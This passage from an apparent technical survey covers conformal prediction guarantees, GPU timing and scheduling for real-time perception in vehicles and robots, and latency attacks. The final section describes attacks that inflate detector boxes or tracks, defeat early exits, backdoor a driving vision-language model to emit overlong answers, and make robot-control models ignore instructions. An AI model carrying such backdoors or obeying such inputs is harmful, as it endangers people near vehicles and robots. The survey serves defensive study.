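The coverage is therefore 90%, and ties can only raise it. With n calibration examples, the lowest error rate available is 1/(n + 1). Below that, the position in the second step would exceed n, and the set would have to include every label.

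### What the 90% is an average of

The probability is an average over random draws of both the calibration set and the new example, as Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*. A developer has only one calibration set, and its threshold may be too low by chance. With 999 examples, the coverage for a particular calibration set usually lies between 88% and 92%. The developer can use a formula in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) to choose a higher threshold. If the threshold is the 938th smallest score instead of the 900th, the coverage is at least 90% for 95% of calibration sets.

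This matters more when errors must be rare. In an earlier example, the vehicle was allowed to miss at most one pedestrian in 10,000 encounters. A calibration set of 9,999 encounters is just large enough for that error rate if the threshold is the largest score. However, about 37% of calibration sets of that size would give a threshold with a higher error rate. Reducing this risk to 5% takes about 30,000 encounters, as many as the rule of three requires.

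The 90% coverage guarantee is also an average over inputs. If 80% of images are taken in daytime and their coverage is 95%, coverage at night could be as low as 70% without violating the guarantee. With enough labelled night images, the developer could calibrate on them separately, but calibration cannot turn an average into a guarantee for an individual pedestrian.

### Video frames and attackers break exchangeability

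Suppose the 999 calibration images are consecutive frames of the same pedestrian, with nearly identical scores. The threshold is then roughly that pedestrian's score. The next pedestrian's score is as likely to be above it as below it, so the coverage is about 50%.

*Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (Chang and Ahmed, 2026) avoids this problem by calibrating on whole driving sessions. Each session contributes one score, the worst from any moment in it, and only the sessions have to be exchangeable. For the street vehicle, the natural unit is an encounter. The vehicle needs three good frames out of nine, so the developer could score each encounter by its third-lowest frame score. In 90% of encounters, the true label would then be in the set for at least three frames.

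The errors can change over time, for example when a robot moves into a denser crowd. *CoCoNav* (2026) describes a navigation method that keeps adjusting its threshold in response to recent errors. This limits the share of misses in the long run, though several can still occur in a row. The method also needs the true outcome soon after each prediction. This is available when it predicts where people will walk, but not when the vehicle fails to detect a pedestrian at all.

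*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that a test image altered by an attacker is no longer exchangeable with clean calibration images. The attacker picks the alteration that raises the true label's score, so the rank of that score is no longer random. If the attacker can always push that rank above 900, the coverage is zero.

### Worst-case scores

*Robust conformal prediction* restores the guarantee against an attacker who can perturb the image by at most ε. For each label y, the program replaces the score on the received image x′ with s_low(x′, y), the lowest score y could have on any image within ε of x′. It then outputs every label for which s_low(x′, y) is at most q.

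The original image x lies within ε of the attacked image x′, so s_low(x′, y) is no higher than the ordinary score of y on x. Therefore, if the ordinary set for x contains the true label, the robust set for x′ does too. Coverage remains at least 90% for any permitted change the attacker makes.

The exact minimum is hard to compute, but any number provably below it is enough. Verifiers can compute one for small networks. Randomized smoothing can do so for any network, but it requires running the network on many noisy copies of each input. Massena and colleagues instead train networks that are *L-Lipschitz* with L = 1 by design. An L-Lipschitz network's output never changes by more than L times the size of the input change. Their score changes by at most 1/(4T) for each unit of change in the network's output, where the developer chooses T. An input change of size ε can therefore lower the score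 by at most ε/(4T). With T = 0.1 and ε = 0.02, that is 0.05, so the developer only has to raise the threshold from, say, 0.80 to 0.85, which adds no computation per frame on the vehicle.

On ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, Massena and colleagues aimed for 90% coverage with ε = 0.02. Their sets contained 111 labels on average and included the true one for 97.4% of images, and the method took 0.012 seconds per image. A smoothing method with 1,024 noisy copies took 7.92 seconds and returned all 1,000 labels every time. However, ε = 0.02 allows only a tiny change to the image. If colour values run from 0 to 1, the attacker can change a single colour value by five steps on the 0 to 255 scale, and nothing else. The method also requires a specially built network, so it cannot protect a developer's existing detector.

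A developer who cannot use such large sets can keep the ordinary ones and calculate how far their coverage could fall under attack. Massena and colleagues provide a bound on this drop that holds for all attack budgets at once, at a stated confidence level. They also found a mistake in an earlier guarantee of this kind, whose proof treated a number calculated from the calibration data as if it were fixed in advance. Their method avoids this error by using a separate set of examples.

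### One noisy copy instead of many

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, add random noise once to each calibration image and once to each new image. The noise is independent, so the examples remain exchangeable and ordinary calibration still works. If an attacker moves the new image by a distance of up to r, the smoothing argument from the previous section limits the damage. With noise of standard deviation σ, the coverage stays at or above

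Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − r/σ).

The smoothing argument gives this bound for each image. The bound also holds for the average over images because it is a convex function of the coverage. The developer calibrates for a higher coverage to make up for the possible loss. With σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, guaranteeing 90% coverage under attack requires calibrating at 96.3%, which means taking the 963rd smallest of 999 scores.

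The table shows results for a ResNet classifier on ImageNet, with 90% guaranteed under attack.

| Attack distance r | Average labels in the set | Sets with at most 5 labels | Coverage without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 14 | 43% | 92.1% |
| 0.25 | 34 | 29% | 96.4% |
| 0.50 | 98 | 16% | 98.9% |
| 0.75 | 275 | 6% | 99.8% |
| 1.00 | 1,000 | 0% | 100% |

The sets are about as small as those the best earlier smoothing method produces with 64 to 128 copies. With a larger model on an H100, one copy takes 33 milliseconds per image and 128 copies take 4.3 seconds. Processing one copy would just fit between two of the street vehicle's frames, but the vehicle would need to carry a data-centre GPU.

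At a distance of 0.06, these sets are far smaller than the Lipschitz-bounded network's sets at 0.02. The networks differ, which may explain part of the gap, but the guarantee is also weaker. With worst-case scores, an image that the ordinary set covers before an attack stays covered after it. Zargarbashi and colleagues guarantee only that attacked images are covered on average over the random noise. An attacker who knows the noise in advance can break the coverage, so the vehicle needs fresh, unpredictable noise for every frame. Even without an attack, the same image can produce a small set with one noise draw and a large set with the next.

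### Calibrating with attacked examples

A less demanding approach is to attack the calibration images too. If the developer uses exactly the attack that the vehicle will face, calibration and test images are exchangeable again. In practice, the developer has to guess the attack's strength. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, measured what happens when the guess is wrong.

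They calibrated for 90% coverage on CIFAR-10 images whose colour values an attack had changed by up to 8 steps out of 255. For a model adversarially trained at 4 steps, coverage was 93.6% against a test attack of 2 steps, 90.7% against 8 steps and 86.1% against 14 steps. It stayed between 88% and 92% for test attacks of 6 to 11 steps. Adversarial training made the prediction sets smaller. When calibration and test attacks both used 8 steps, the sets contained an average of 8.0 of the ten labels without adversarial training, 4.4 with training at 4 steps and 2.7 with training at 8 steps.

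Calibrating against a strong attack does not guarantee coverage against a weak one. Qian and Xing's theory predicts higher coverage under a weaker test attack, but their detailed results contain exceptions. With training at 12 steps and calibration at 8, coverage was 90.0% against an attack of 8 steps but only 70.7% against an attack of 2. This may be because all the attacks made a single move towards a higher loss, and a model trained against such an attack can learn to recognise its traces. As with any result measured under attack, a better search for attacks could lower these figures.

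### When a larger set is useless to a planner

A planner has to act safely for every label in the set. If the set is {pedestrian, cyclist}, the ambiguity does no harm because the vehicle should brake for either. If the set is {pedestrian, shadow}, the vehicle has to brake even when the object is only a shadow. A set of all labels has perfect coverage, but it would make the vehicle stop for every object.

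Zargarbashi and colleagues also calibrated a program that marks every part of a street scene where a pedestrian might be, allowing it to miss 15% of pedestrian pixels on average. Pedestrians filled 1.6% of the images, but the program had to mark 18.9%, or 25.2% with protection against changes of up to 0.06. A planner would have great difficulty driving down a street if it had to avoid a quarter of its view.

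Average set size does not measure this problem well. A method that returns one label for half the images and all 1,000 for the rest has an average of about 500. A method that always returns 100 labels has a much smaller average but, as Zargarbashi and colleagues argue, is less useful. For the street vehicle, a better measure would be how often the set causes unnecessary braking.

An attacker can also enlarge the prediction sets, which can leave the vehicle unable to move even if the sets still contain the correct label as often as guaranteed. Bao, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*, developed an attack that makes as many wrong labels as possible look plausible, without needing to know the threshold. In their tests, it produced larger sets than earlier attacks. They also trained a model against the attack, which made its sets smaller.

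When a program predicts movement, the prediction set is a region of space instead of a list of labels. *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026) describes planners that steer around such regions. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) reports that, after conformal calibration, coverage for motorway traffic came close to the 95% target, but the regions grew as the program predicted further ahead, up to five seconds. If the regions fill every lane, the planner's only safe option is to stop.

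### Measured results in vehicles and robots

The score can be any measurable error, including an error in predicted running time. Chang and Ahmed use the error in a predicted distance. When their planner picks a trajectory, a program predicts the smallest gap to any other road user over the next four seconds. The score is the predicted gap minus the real one. They subtract the threshold q from later predictions to obtain a certified minimum gap. They calibrate after the planner has chosen, because a planner that selects for large predicted gaps tends to choose trajectories whose gaps the program has overestimated.

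They tested this on 300 recorded driving sessions with a target of 90%. With a single prediction of how others would move, the deduction was 1.43 metres, and 68.7% of the chosen trajectories had a certified gap of zero or more. Averaging over the worst of several predicted futures reduced the deduction to 0.03 metres and raised the share to 87.3%. The real gap was at least as large as the certified one in 93.3% to 96.7% of test sessions, depending on the version.

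The target is too weak for a safety case because it allows up to 10% of all sessions to have both a certificate and a collision, which would be 11.5% of the certified ones. Each session contributed only one planning decision, so the results do not cover a whole drive. A vehicle that rejects uncertified plans also drives differently, so its sessions no longer resemble those used for calibration. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* addresses this by adding to the threshold a bound on how much the new behaviour can change the scores.

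In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) come much closer to a safety standard. Their program watches a person through two cameras and predicts a sphere around the future position of each joint. The robot may continue only if it can stop before it reaches any sphere. The spheres had 7.6 times less volume than regions based on the usual industrial assumption that a person can move at up to 2 metres a second in any direction. When an input looks unfamiliar, the program uses its earlier predictions instead. This cut interruptions to the robot's work by 24%.

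Thumm and colleagues calibrate in ordinary space, where collisions happen. They cite an earlier method that calibrated inside a model's compressed representation of human movement. Its target coverage was 95%, but its coverage in ordinary space was only 79.3%.

They put the probability of a dangerous failure at no more than 9.5 in ten million per hour, with 99.999% confidence. This is just below the limit of one in a million for the safety level that such robots commonly need, though that level also has other requirements. The figure assumes that people behave as they did in the test data and spend 2.3 minutes of each hour within the robot's reach. If someone worked there for the full hour and the risk rose in proportion, the bound would be 26 times higher, well above the limit.

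## Meeting deadlines on shared hardware

The street vehicle has about 33 milliseconds to process each frame. It can miss that deadline even without an attack, because the detector shares a computer with other programs and some scenes take more computation than others.

### From camera to output

On a typical computer with a GPU, each frame goes through five steps:

1. The image arrives in memory, and an interrupt signal alerts the operating system.
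2. The operating system wakes the detection program, which may have to wait for a processor core.
3. The program copies the image to the GPU, if the GPU has its own memory, and launches *kernels*, the small programs that run there.
4. The GPU runs the kernels. They may have to queue behind another program's kernels or compete with them for memory, and their speed depends on the clock rates of the GPU and the memory.
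5. The detection program waits for the GPU to finish, then filters the boxes and passes them to the tracker.

The time needed for the last step, tracking, depends on how many objects are in the image. In *VIRTUOSO*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2021) found that tracking one object took about 6.5 milliseconds on a small Nvidia computer, while tracking 100 took 344 milliseconds. A vehicle could therefore respond late at a crowded crossing, where a prompt response matters most.

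The third and fourth steps are hard to interrupt. According to *A Survey of Real-time Scheduling on Accelerator-based Heterogeneous Architecture* (Zou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), an ordinary processor core can suspend one program to run a more urgent one, but a memory copy generally runs to the end once it starts. Most GPUs and similar accelerators also lack the circuits for suspending work, because manufacturers use the space and power for computation.

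Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems*, timed an entire path of this kind, though without a neural network. They lit an LED in front of a camera and used a light sensor on a screen to record when the flash appeared. The delay averaged 24 milliseconds, with a maximum of 35. When the images went straight into GPU memory, the average fell to 16.2 milliseconds and the maximum to 18.8.

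### Averages and percentiles are not bounds

Sinha and colleagues also ran an image classifier 50,000 times while other programs used the disk and memory heavily. The median time was 0.83 milliseconds and the longest was 98 milliseconds, even though they had reserved a processor core for the program that launched the classifier. Such a stall barely changes the average, and it doesn't show in the 99th percentile either, because the slowest 1% of runs can exceed that value by any amount.

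Late frames do the most harm when they come in a row. Kang (2026) found in *Edge-Inference Governors Need Memory-Clock State* that after one missed deadline, the probability of missing the next was as high as 0.74, compared with 0.001 if misses were independent. The longest run was 16 misses, which would outlast the nine frames the vehicle has to detect a pedestrian.

In Kang's tests, the 99.99th percentile latency was at most 10% above the median when clock rates were fixed and no other programs were competing for the hardware. The large delays came from conditions that such tests leave out, so their percentiles can be falsely reassuring.

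### Bounding the work and bounding the time

*Worst-case execution time* is an upper bound on how long a piece of code can take on given hardware. *Static analysis* derives it without running the code. An analyst finds the longest path through the program and adds up the longest possible time for each step, using a model of the processor and its caches. Engineers can instead run the program many times and take the longest measurement, usually adding a margin. *From Tracepoints to Timeliness* (2025) explains that static bounds can be far too pessimistic and that measurements may miss the worst case.

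Many neural networks suit static analysis in one respect, because they perform the same operations on every image. But the analysis also needs a model of the GPU, which is difficult to build. *DARIS* (Babaei and Chantem, 2025) describes GPUs as gray boxes, whose workings are only partly visible from outside. Thousands of threads also compete for caches and memory, so the time for one operation depends on what else is running. A developer can avoid the interference by running one network at a time, which wastes capacity, or assume the worst interference imaginable, which gives a bound too long to be useful. Sinha and colleagues cite a 2025 method that bounds the time of a single block of GPU threads, which is far less than a complete detector running on a busy computer.

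Bounding the amount of work is easier than bounding the time. Takano (2026), in *Conditional Work Bounds and Timing Evidence for an Industrial NDT Scan Matcher*, did this for a program in Autoware, an open-source system for driving vehicles. The program is not a learned component. It locates the vehicle by repeatedly adjusting the position of a LiDAR scan until it fits a map, so its running time varies with the scene. Takano's version accepts at most 2,000 scan points, compares each with at most 64 nearby map cells and makes at most 31 passes. The main calculation can therefore run no more than

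2,000 × 64 × 31 = 3,968,000 times.

Takano built artificial inputs to stress the program, including one that reaches this limit. On one processor core, the lowest median time was 7.7 milliseconds, but the slowest run took 988 milliseconds with the original program and 611 with Takano's version. The program has 100 milliseconds before the next scan arrives. Because the inputs were artificial and some tests used settings that differ from Autoware's, the results do not prove that a vehicle would be this late on the road. But ordinary driving would probably not have revealed the problem, because no point in 22,416 recorded frames had more than ten map cells nearby.

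The work limit is valid on any processor. Turning it into a time limit would require a maximum time for each calculation, including delays from memory and the operating system, and Takano does not claim to have one. The limit is still useful because it exposes unusual inputs. If a point has more than 64 map cells nearby, the program uses the first 64 and marks the result as unreliable. The street vehicle could similarly limit how many objects it tracks, provided it reports when it leaves some out.

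### Estimating rare delays from measurements

When engineers can't derive a worst-case execution time, they often estimate a *probabilistic worst-case execution time*, which a run exceeds with no more than a stated probability, such as one in a million. By the rule of three, testing a one-in-a-million limit directly would take about three million independent runs. Engineers can use *extreme-value theory* to extrapolate from fewer.

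The usual method keeps only the measurements above a high threshold u and fits a curve to them, the generalised Pareto distribution:

P(T > u + y) = ζ × (1 + ξy/s)^(−1/ξ).

Here T is the execution time, y is the excess over the threshold, ζ is the share of runs above the threshold, and s is the scale of the excesses. The shape ξ determines how quickly long times become rare. If ξ is negative, there is a longest possible time. If it is zero, the probability of long times falls exponentially. If it is positive, very long times remain fairly likely.

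Suppose an engineer times 10,000 frames on the street vehicle, 5% take longer than 30 milliseconds, and s is 0.4 milliseconds. The table shows what three values of ξ would imply.

| Shape ξ | Time exceeded once in 1,000 frames | Time exceeded once in a million frames |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 31.3 ms | 32.6 ms |
| 0 | 31.6 ms | 34.3 ms |
| 0.1 | 31.9 ms | 37.8 ms |

Only the first curve meets the 33-millisecond deadline at an exceedance probability of one in a million. Yet at one in 1,000, which 10,000 frames are enough to test, the three curves differ by just 0.6 milliseconds. The extrapolated bound depends heavily on small differences among the few slowest frames.

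It also depends on several assumptions:

- The measurements must be independent, or the analysis must correct for their dependence. Kang's runs of misses show how badly this can fail.
- They must come from one distribution. *Probabilistic Models for the Execution Time in Stochastic Scheduling* (2020) argues that this is reasonable for a single path through a program but not across different paths.
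- The curve must be of the right type. *Worst-Case Convergence Time of ML Algorithms via Extreme Value Theory* (2024) cites evidence that fixing the type in advance can produce unsafe estimates.
- The test conditions must represent those in operation. No curve fitted on an idle computer can predict the effect of a logging program that was not running.

*Physics-Bounded mmWave Sensing for Schedulable, Privacy-Preserving Human Pose Estimation* (2026) applies the method to a radar system that estimates people's postures. With 10,000 frames for each operating profile, ξ was between −0.12 and −0.08. The one-in-a-million times were 0.4 to 1.3 milliseconds longer than a simpler estimate, the 99.9th percentile plus 5%, which would therefore have been slightly too low for that target. The paper presents its result as a high-confidence bound from measurements, not a proof. At 30 frames a second, a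 rate of one late frame in a million would produce a late frame about every nine hours.

The choice of threshold is another weakness, because no definitive rule exists for where the tail begins. Toba, Yano and Azumi (2025), in *Generalized Inequality-based Approach for Probabilistic WCET Estimation*, avoid it with an inequality that holds for any distribution. For every positive, increasing function f,

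P(T ≥ b) ≤ (average of f(T)) ÷ f(b).

With f(T) = T and an average of 28 milliseconds, the bound shows only that at most 84% of frames take 33.3 milliseconds or longer. Raising T to a higher power usually gives a tighter bound, but then one very slow run can dominate the average. For one Autoware function, the resulting one-in-1,000 estimate was about twice the longest observed time. Toba and colleagues use functions that level off for large T, which reduces the influence of such runs and gives tighter bounds.

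The inequality is exact for the true average, but the developer has only an average of measurements. That average omits any delay that never occurred during testing, so this method needs representative test conditions as much as the other does.

### Real-time priority

Chen, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your AI Fast Enough to Run a Fusion Reactor?*, tested neural networks on the control computers of DIII-D, a fusion experiment in the United States. One network must estimate the state of the plasma 1,000 times a second. They ran it for 20 seconds at a time, with random inputs, while other processes kept the same processor core busy.

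| Scheduling and load | On the processor core: slowest response | Missed, of 20,000 | On an A100 GPU: slowest response | Missed, of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one busy process | 0.36 ms | 0 | 0.29 ms | 0 |
| Ordinary, four busy processes | 10.7 s | 19,935 | 0.2 s | 18,937 |
| Real-time priority, four busy processes | 0.34 ms | 0 | 0.26 ms | 0 |

Linux normally divides a core's time among the programs that are ready to run on it. When four other programs competed for the core, the network's program fell behind and late responses piled up. Moving the network to the GPU barely helped, because a program on the crowded core still had to start every run. Giving that program real-time priority, which lets it run ahead of ordinary programs whenever it has work to do, eliminated the missed deadlines.

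The setting is free, so a developer who has not used it has little excuse for blaming missed deadlines on the hardware. But 20,000 successes in one run are weak evidence about rare delays. Even if the successes were independent, they would only support a claim that the miss rate is at most about one in 7,000.

Priority on the processor also does not control the order of work inside the GPU. When Chen and colleagues ran all their networks on one A100, including two large ones, 8.8% of the runs due every millisecond were late. Giving the small networks priority on the GPU did not prevent the delays, because a kernel that has started keeps running. They met every deadline only after merging all networks that ran at the same rate into one program. The merged program used 82% of each millisecond.

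### Taking the processor out of the loop

Sinha and colleagues, all at Nvidia, go further and take the CPU out of per-frame processing. At startup, the CPU loads a complete processing loop onto the GPU. The GPU then checks for each new image, runs the network and writes the output without waiting for the operating system.

Under the same heavy background load, the fastest and slowest runs differed by at most 0.086 milliseconds for each of five classifiers, including the one that had stalled for 98 milliseconds. With the processor in control, the difference was more than a millisecond for all five. In the camera test, the longest delay fell from 18.8 to 13.4 milliseconds.

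These results require fixed clock rates, memory reserved in advance and a fixed share of the GPU for each loop. Even then, the loops share the GPU's cache and memory connection. When ten loops ran together, 99.9% of the runs finished within 0.05 milliseconds, but the slowest took 0.40 milliseconds. The method removes one source of delay but does not bound the worst-case delay from the others.

### Dividing up a GPU

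If several programs must share a GPU, the developer can give each a fixed part of it. Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026), in *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, compared three Nvidia mechanisms:

- Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets kernels from different programs run at the same time but does not isolate them properly.
- Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides both the computing units and the memory in hardware.
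- Green Contexts reserve computing units for a program but leave the memory shared.

Researchers first found the highest rate at which each network could run alone without being late. They then started a second copy, increased its rate step by step and counted how often the first was late. On an A100, MIG kept late results close to zero for a medium-sized network, but a large network had some late results at high rates.

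The small Jetson boards in the study do not support MIG. On the Jetson Orin Nano, Green Contexts isolated the programs poorly. The two networks together brought the board close to its 20-watt limit, and the GPU's clock repeatedly dropped to about half its maximum rate. On the larger Orin AGX, which allows 50 watts, Green Contexts worked almost as well as MIG had on the A100. Partitioning a GPU evidently cannot guarantee a program's speed if the partitions share limited power.

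Partitions also take away capacity that a program could otherwise use. One large classifier ran at 33 images a second with the whole Orin Nano but only 18 with half of it. With half, it would miss the deadline set by a camera running at 30 frames a second, although its timing would be more predictable.

### When the clock rate changes

Embedded computers often lower their clock rates to save energy. A program called a *governor* predicts how long a network will take at each rate and picks the lowest one that should meet the deadline. Kang shows that such predictions fail if they ignore the memory's clock rate, which can change separately from the GPU's.

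An ordinary change of power mode can cause this failure. On the Jetson Orin NX, memory runs at 3,199 MHz in the 25-watt mode and 2,133 MHz in the 15-watt mode. Kang fitted the predictions in the 25-watt mode and used them in the 15-watt mode. With deadlines of 4.6 to 5.0 milliseconds, the governor set the GPU clock too low, and the network missed 25% to 28% of its deadlines. Correcting the predictions with two new measurements at the lower memory clock reduced misses to at most 0.9%. On a smaller board, the same correction reduced misses from 100% to 0.1%.

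Kang calls a setting feasible if it misses fewer than 2% of deadlines. At 30 frames a second, a 2% miss rate means one late frame every 1.7 seconds on average, so this is a quality-of-service standard, not a hard deadline.

Idle time can also slow a GPU down. When Chen and colleagues moved their small networks from the A100 to a processor core, the GPU sometimes lowered its clock between bursts of work, and one large network missed 112 of 36,000 deadlines. It had missed none while the small networks shared the GPU and kept it busy. Timing tests therefore have to run the complete set of programs at their real rates and in the power mode that the vehicle will use.

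### Scheduling by deadline

A *deadline-aware scheduler* decides which network runs next according to priority and remaining time. Its main problem on a GPU is work it cannot interrupt. Suppose the street vehicle's detector needs 30 milliseconds and a lower-priority network has just begun a piece of work that takes 8. The detector finishes after 38 milliseconds and misses its deadline. If the developer divides the other network's work into pieces of at most 3 milliseconds, the detector finishes after at most 33 and barely meets its deadline.

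Babaei and Chantem's scheduler, DARIS, divides networks into such stages and gives each a share of the overall deadline in proportion to its longest recent execution time. If four stages recently took up to 4, 8, 6 and 2 milliseconds, a 33-millisecond deadline is split into 6.6, 13.2, 9.9 and 3.3 milliseconds. When a stage is late, DARIS raises the priority of the next one. It also rejects low-priority work that it predicts will not fit.

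Babaei and Chantem tested the DARIS scheduler on a desktop GPU with 50% more work than the GPU could handle. No high-priority network missed a deadline. Among the low-priority jobs that DARIS accepted, fewer than 7% missed their deadlines under MPS sharing, and about 2% or less did at the settings that completed the most work. With another sharing method, the miss rate reached 25%.

Babaei and Chantem state that the scheduler does not guarantee high-priority deadlines. It uses the longest recent time as a prediction, and the next frame can take longer. Zou and colleagues distinguish such schedulers from those for hard deadlines, where an analyst proves in advance that every response will be on time. That proof requires a worst-case time for each step, which is difficult to find on a GPU.

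### Doing less work when time is short

*Adaptive inference* changes how much computation each frame receives. There are three common ways to do it.

An *early exit* is an additional output partway through a network. If that output's confidence is high enough, the program skips the remaining layers. This shortens the average time, but a difficult image still goes through every layer, so the worst case does not improve. If the program instead uses whatever output is ready when time runs out, it can meet the deadline, but with lower accuracy on the hardest images.

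Smaller inputs reduce the computation needed for each image. Halving the width and height leaves a quarter of the pixels, which cuts computation to about a quarter in many detectors but also leaves a distant pedestrian with only a quarter as many pixels.

The third way is to run the detector only occasionally and let a much faster tracker follow its boxes in between. The average time per frame is then

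(detector time + (i − 1) × tracker time) ÷ i,

where the detector runs once every i frames. The trouble is that a tracker cannot find a new pedestrian. Suppose the street vehicle's detector runs every eight frames and someone steps out just after it has run. The first seven frames contain no detection, so at most two of the nine can be correct, one fewer than the safety goal requires. The detector has to run at least every seven frames, even if it never makes a mistake.

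*ApproxDet* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes an early detection system that adjusts its settings while it runs. It can change the detector's input size, the number of regions it examines, the interval between detections, the type of tracker and the tracker's image size. The system estimates how busy the GPU is from recent running times, then selects the combination with the best predicted accuracy within the time limit. Its average latency was 52% lower than that of YOLOv3, a standard detector, and its accuracy was 11.1% higher.

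Virtuoso, the successor that Lee and colleagues described a year later, adds energy limits and offers 155 combinations. One fast combination took 19.3 milliseconds per frame on an otherwise idle Jetson AGX Xavier. When another program used half of the GPU, the same combination took 38 milliseconds, too long for a camera running at 30 frames a second, though its accuracy stayed at 51.3 mAP. Another combination met the limit under the same load, at 24.9 milliseconds, but its accuracy was five points lower, at 46.3 mAP.

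Kang's 2026 system adapts the clock rate and can also reject a deadline. Before a task starts, short tests measure how the memory clock, long outputs and other programs on the GPU affect its timing. In one trial, a language model produced 2,000 tokens while a vision network ran ten times a second. A version that did not account for the vision network accepted a deadline of 28 milliseconds per token and missed it 32% of the time. The full version accepted only deadlines of at least 44 milliseconds per token and missed them 0.11% of the time.

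### What an adaptive system can promise

Virtuoso's scheduler always picks the most accurate combination whose *predicted* latency is within the limit, but this does not guarantee that the next frame will be on time. If another program starts using the GPU just after the choice, that frame can be late, and the system can react only afterwards.

Virtuoso's latency is also an average over a group of frames. Its most accurate detector took 245 milliseconds per frame when it ran on every frame. With a tracker and long intervals between detector runs, the average fell to 5.4 milliseconds, but each run presumably still took about 245 milliseconds. For the street vehicle, that spans more than seven frames. The developer would have to run the detector in the background and show that the tracker still delivers its boxes on time.

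An adaptive system can guarantee a deadline for every frame only if at least one of its options has a known worst-case time and the system starts that option early enough. If a small detector never took more than 8 milliseconds, the vehicle could wait for the large one until 25 milliseconds had passed. The GPU would then have to be free for the small detector at that moment, and it might not be if work already running on it could not be interrupted.

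## Attacks that slow inference down

A *latency attack* is an input or other interference that an attacker uses to slow inference down, whether or not the answer is wrong. If the answer stays correct, a developer who monitors only accuracy will not notice the attack.

Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, find that most of these attacks work the same way. The attacker increases the number of items that some stage of the system has to process or generate, such as boxes, tracks, words or reasoning steps, so that stage takes longer. An ordinary denial-of-service attack sends a huge number of requests, and the operator can limit how many to accept. Such a limit does not help here, because a camera image has the same number of pixels whether the detector finds five objects in it or 500.

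### Box filtering

Many detectors first produce several overlapping boxes for each object. A step called *non-maximum suppression* keeps the box with the highest confidence, deletes the boxes that overlap it heavily, and repeats this with the rest. If few boxes overlap, it has to compare almost every pair, which takes about n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n boxes. That is about 4,950 for 100 boxes and 180 million for 19,000 boxes.

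Xia, Gao and Shi present an attack of this type, called Groundswell, in *Investigating Stealthy Latency Attacks Against Camera-Based Object Detection Systems*. According to Gu, Gao and colleagues, its most aggressive version increased the number of boxes from 101 to about 19,000 and the time per image from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds. The time grew much less than the number of boxes because the rest of the detector was unaffected. This version also removed 82% of the original detections. A less conspicuous version kept 64% of them and took 24.0 milliseconds. Only the aggressive version would make the street vehicle miss its 33-millisecond deadline, and it would hide most pedestrians anyway.

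The survey also describes a study by Monteuuis and colleagues, who re-tested four published attacks on box filtering with 15 detectors. The attacks did not carry over to other versions or sizes of the detector they were made for. From timing measurements, Monteuuis and colleagues calculated that box filtering on a GPU could take at most 100 to 500 milliseconds, because the detectors cannot produce enough boxes to make it take longer. On an ordinary processor, the maximum time depended on how many boxes the detector could pass to the filter. YOLOv5 passes up to 25,000, which could take two seconds to filter, while YOLOv8 passes at most 8,000 and stayed under half a second. These limits are reassuring for systems with loose deadlines, but they do not show that a vehicle with a 33-millisecond deadline would meet it under attack.

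### Tracking

A tracker keeps a list of known objects, called tracks. For each new frame, it predicts where every track should be, matches the predictions to the detector's boxes, and starts new tracks for unmatched boxes. When an object disappears, the tracker keeps its track, commonly for 30 frames, because the object may only be hidden, like a person who has walked behind a parked van.

This memory lets the effect of an attack accumulate across frames. If false boxes keep appearing in new places, the tracker adds tracks faster than it deletes them. The list can grow to about R × D tracks, where R is the memory in frames and D is the maximum number of boxes per frame. For example, even if a detector is limited to 300 boxes per frame, a tracker with a 30-frame memory could have about 9,000 tracks to match.

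*SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) exploited this in four combinations of detector and tracker. On average, the tracking stage became about 450 times slower and the whole pipeline about 28 times slower. Gu, Gao and colleagues later reported a test on a Jetson AGX Orin in which the attack increased the average number of tracks from about 20 to 1,678 and the tracking time from 3.3 to 140 milliseconds. The tracker's accuracy score also fell from 57 to 1, so an accuracy monitor would have detected the attack in this case.

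In a driving simulator, SlowTrack caused crashes in about 95% of runs, compared with about 30% for earlier attacks and none without an attack. Ma and colleagues ran each combination of tracker and traffic scenario ten times. They measured the delays separately and inserted them into the driving software instead of feeding it altered images. The results therefore show how delays of about a second affect that software, not how easily an attacker could cause them.

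### Early exits and language models

An attack called DeepSloth keeps a network's confidence too low for an early exit, so nearly every image goes through all the layers. In one test, where the later layers ran on a remote server, the attack raised the average time from 0.5 to about 11 milliseconds on one set of images (a factor of 22) and from 7.4 to about 11 milliseconds on another (a factor of 1.5).

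Such an attack can increase the computation time for a frame only up to the time the full network takes. If the developer has reserved that much time for every frame, the attack only removes the time savings. The system will start to miss deadlines, however, if the developer has used the saved time for another program.

Some planners use a *vision-language model*, which takes in camera images and outputs its decision as text. It produces one token at a time, so longer answers take more time. The survey describes an attack in which someone tampers with the training of such a driving model so that it behaves normally until a certain pattern of reflections appears in the image, and then outputs an abnormally long answer. At 20 milliseconds per token, a 25-token answer would take half a second, while a 500-token answer would take 10 seconds, during which the street vehicle travels 100 metres.

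A limit on the length of the answer stops an attack from extending it indefinitely, but the model may reach the limit before it has written a necessary command such as "brake". The limit also determines how severe a reported slowdown looks, because an attack that runs to the limit would look much weaker if the operator had set a lower one. Of 1,455 public translation models that one group examined, 1,370 allowed 500 to 600 tokens, far more than a typical translation needs.

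Other attacks make a robot stop without increasing its computation, so limiting computation would not prevent them. In the FreezeVLA study, a single altered image made robot-control models ignore their instructions in 76% of trials on average.

### Detectors without box filtering

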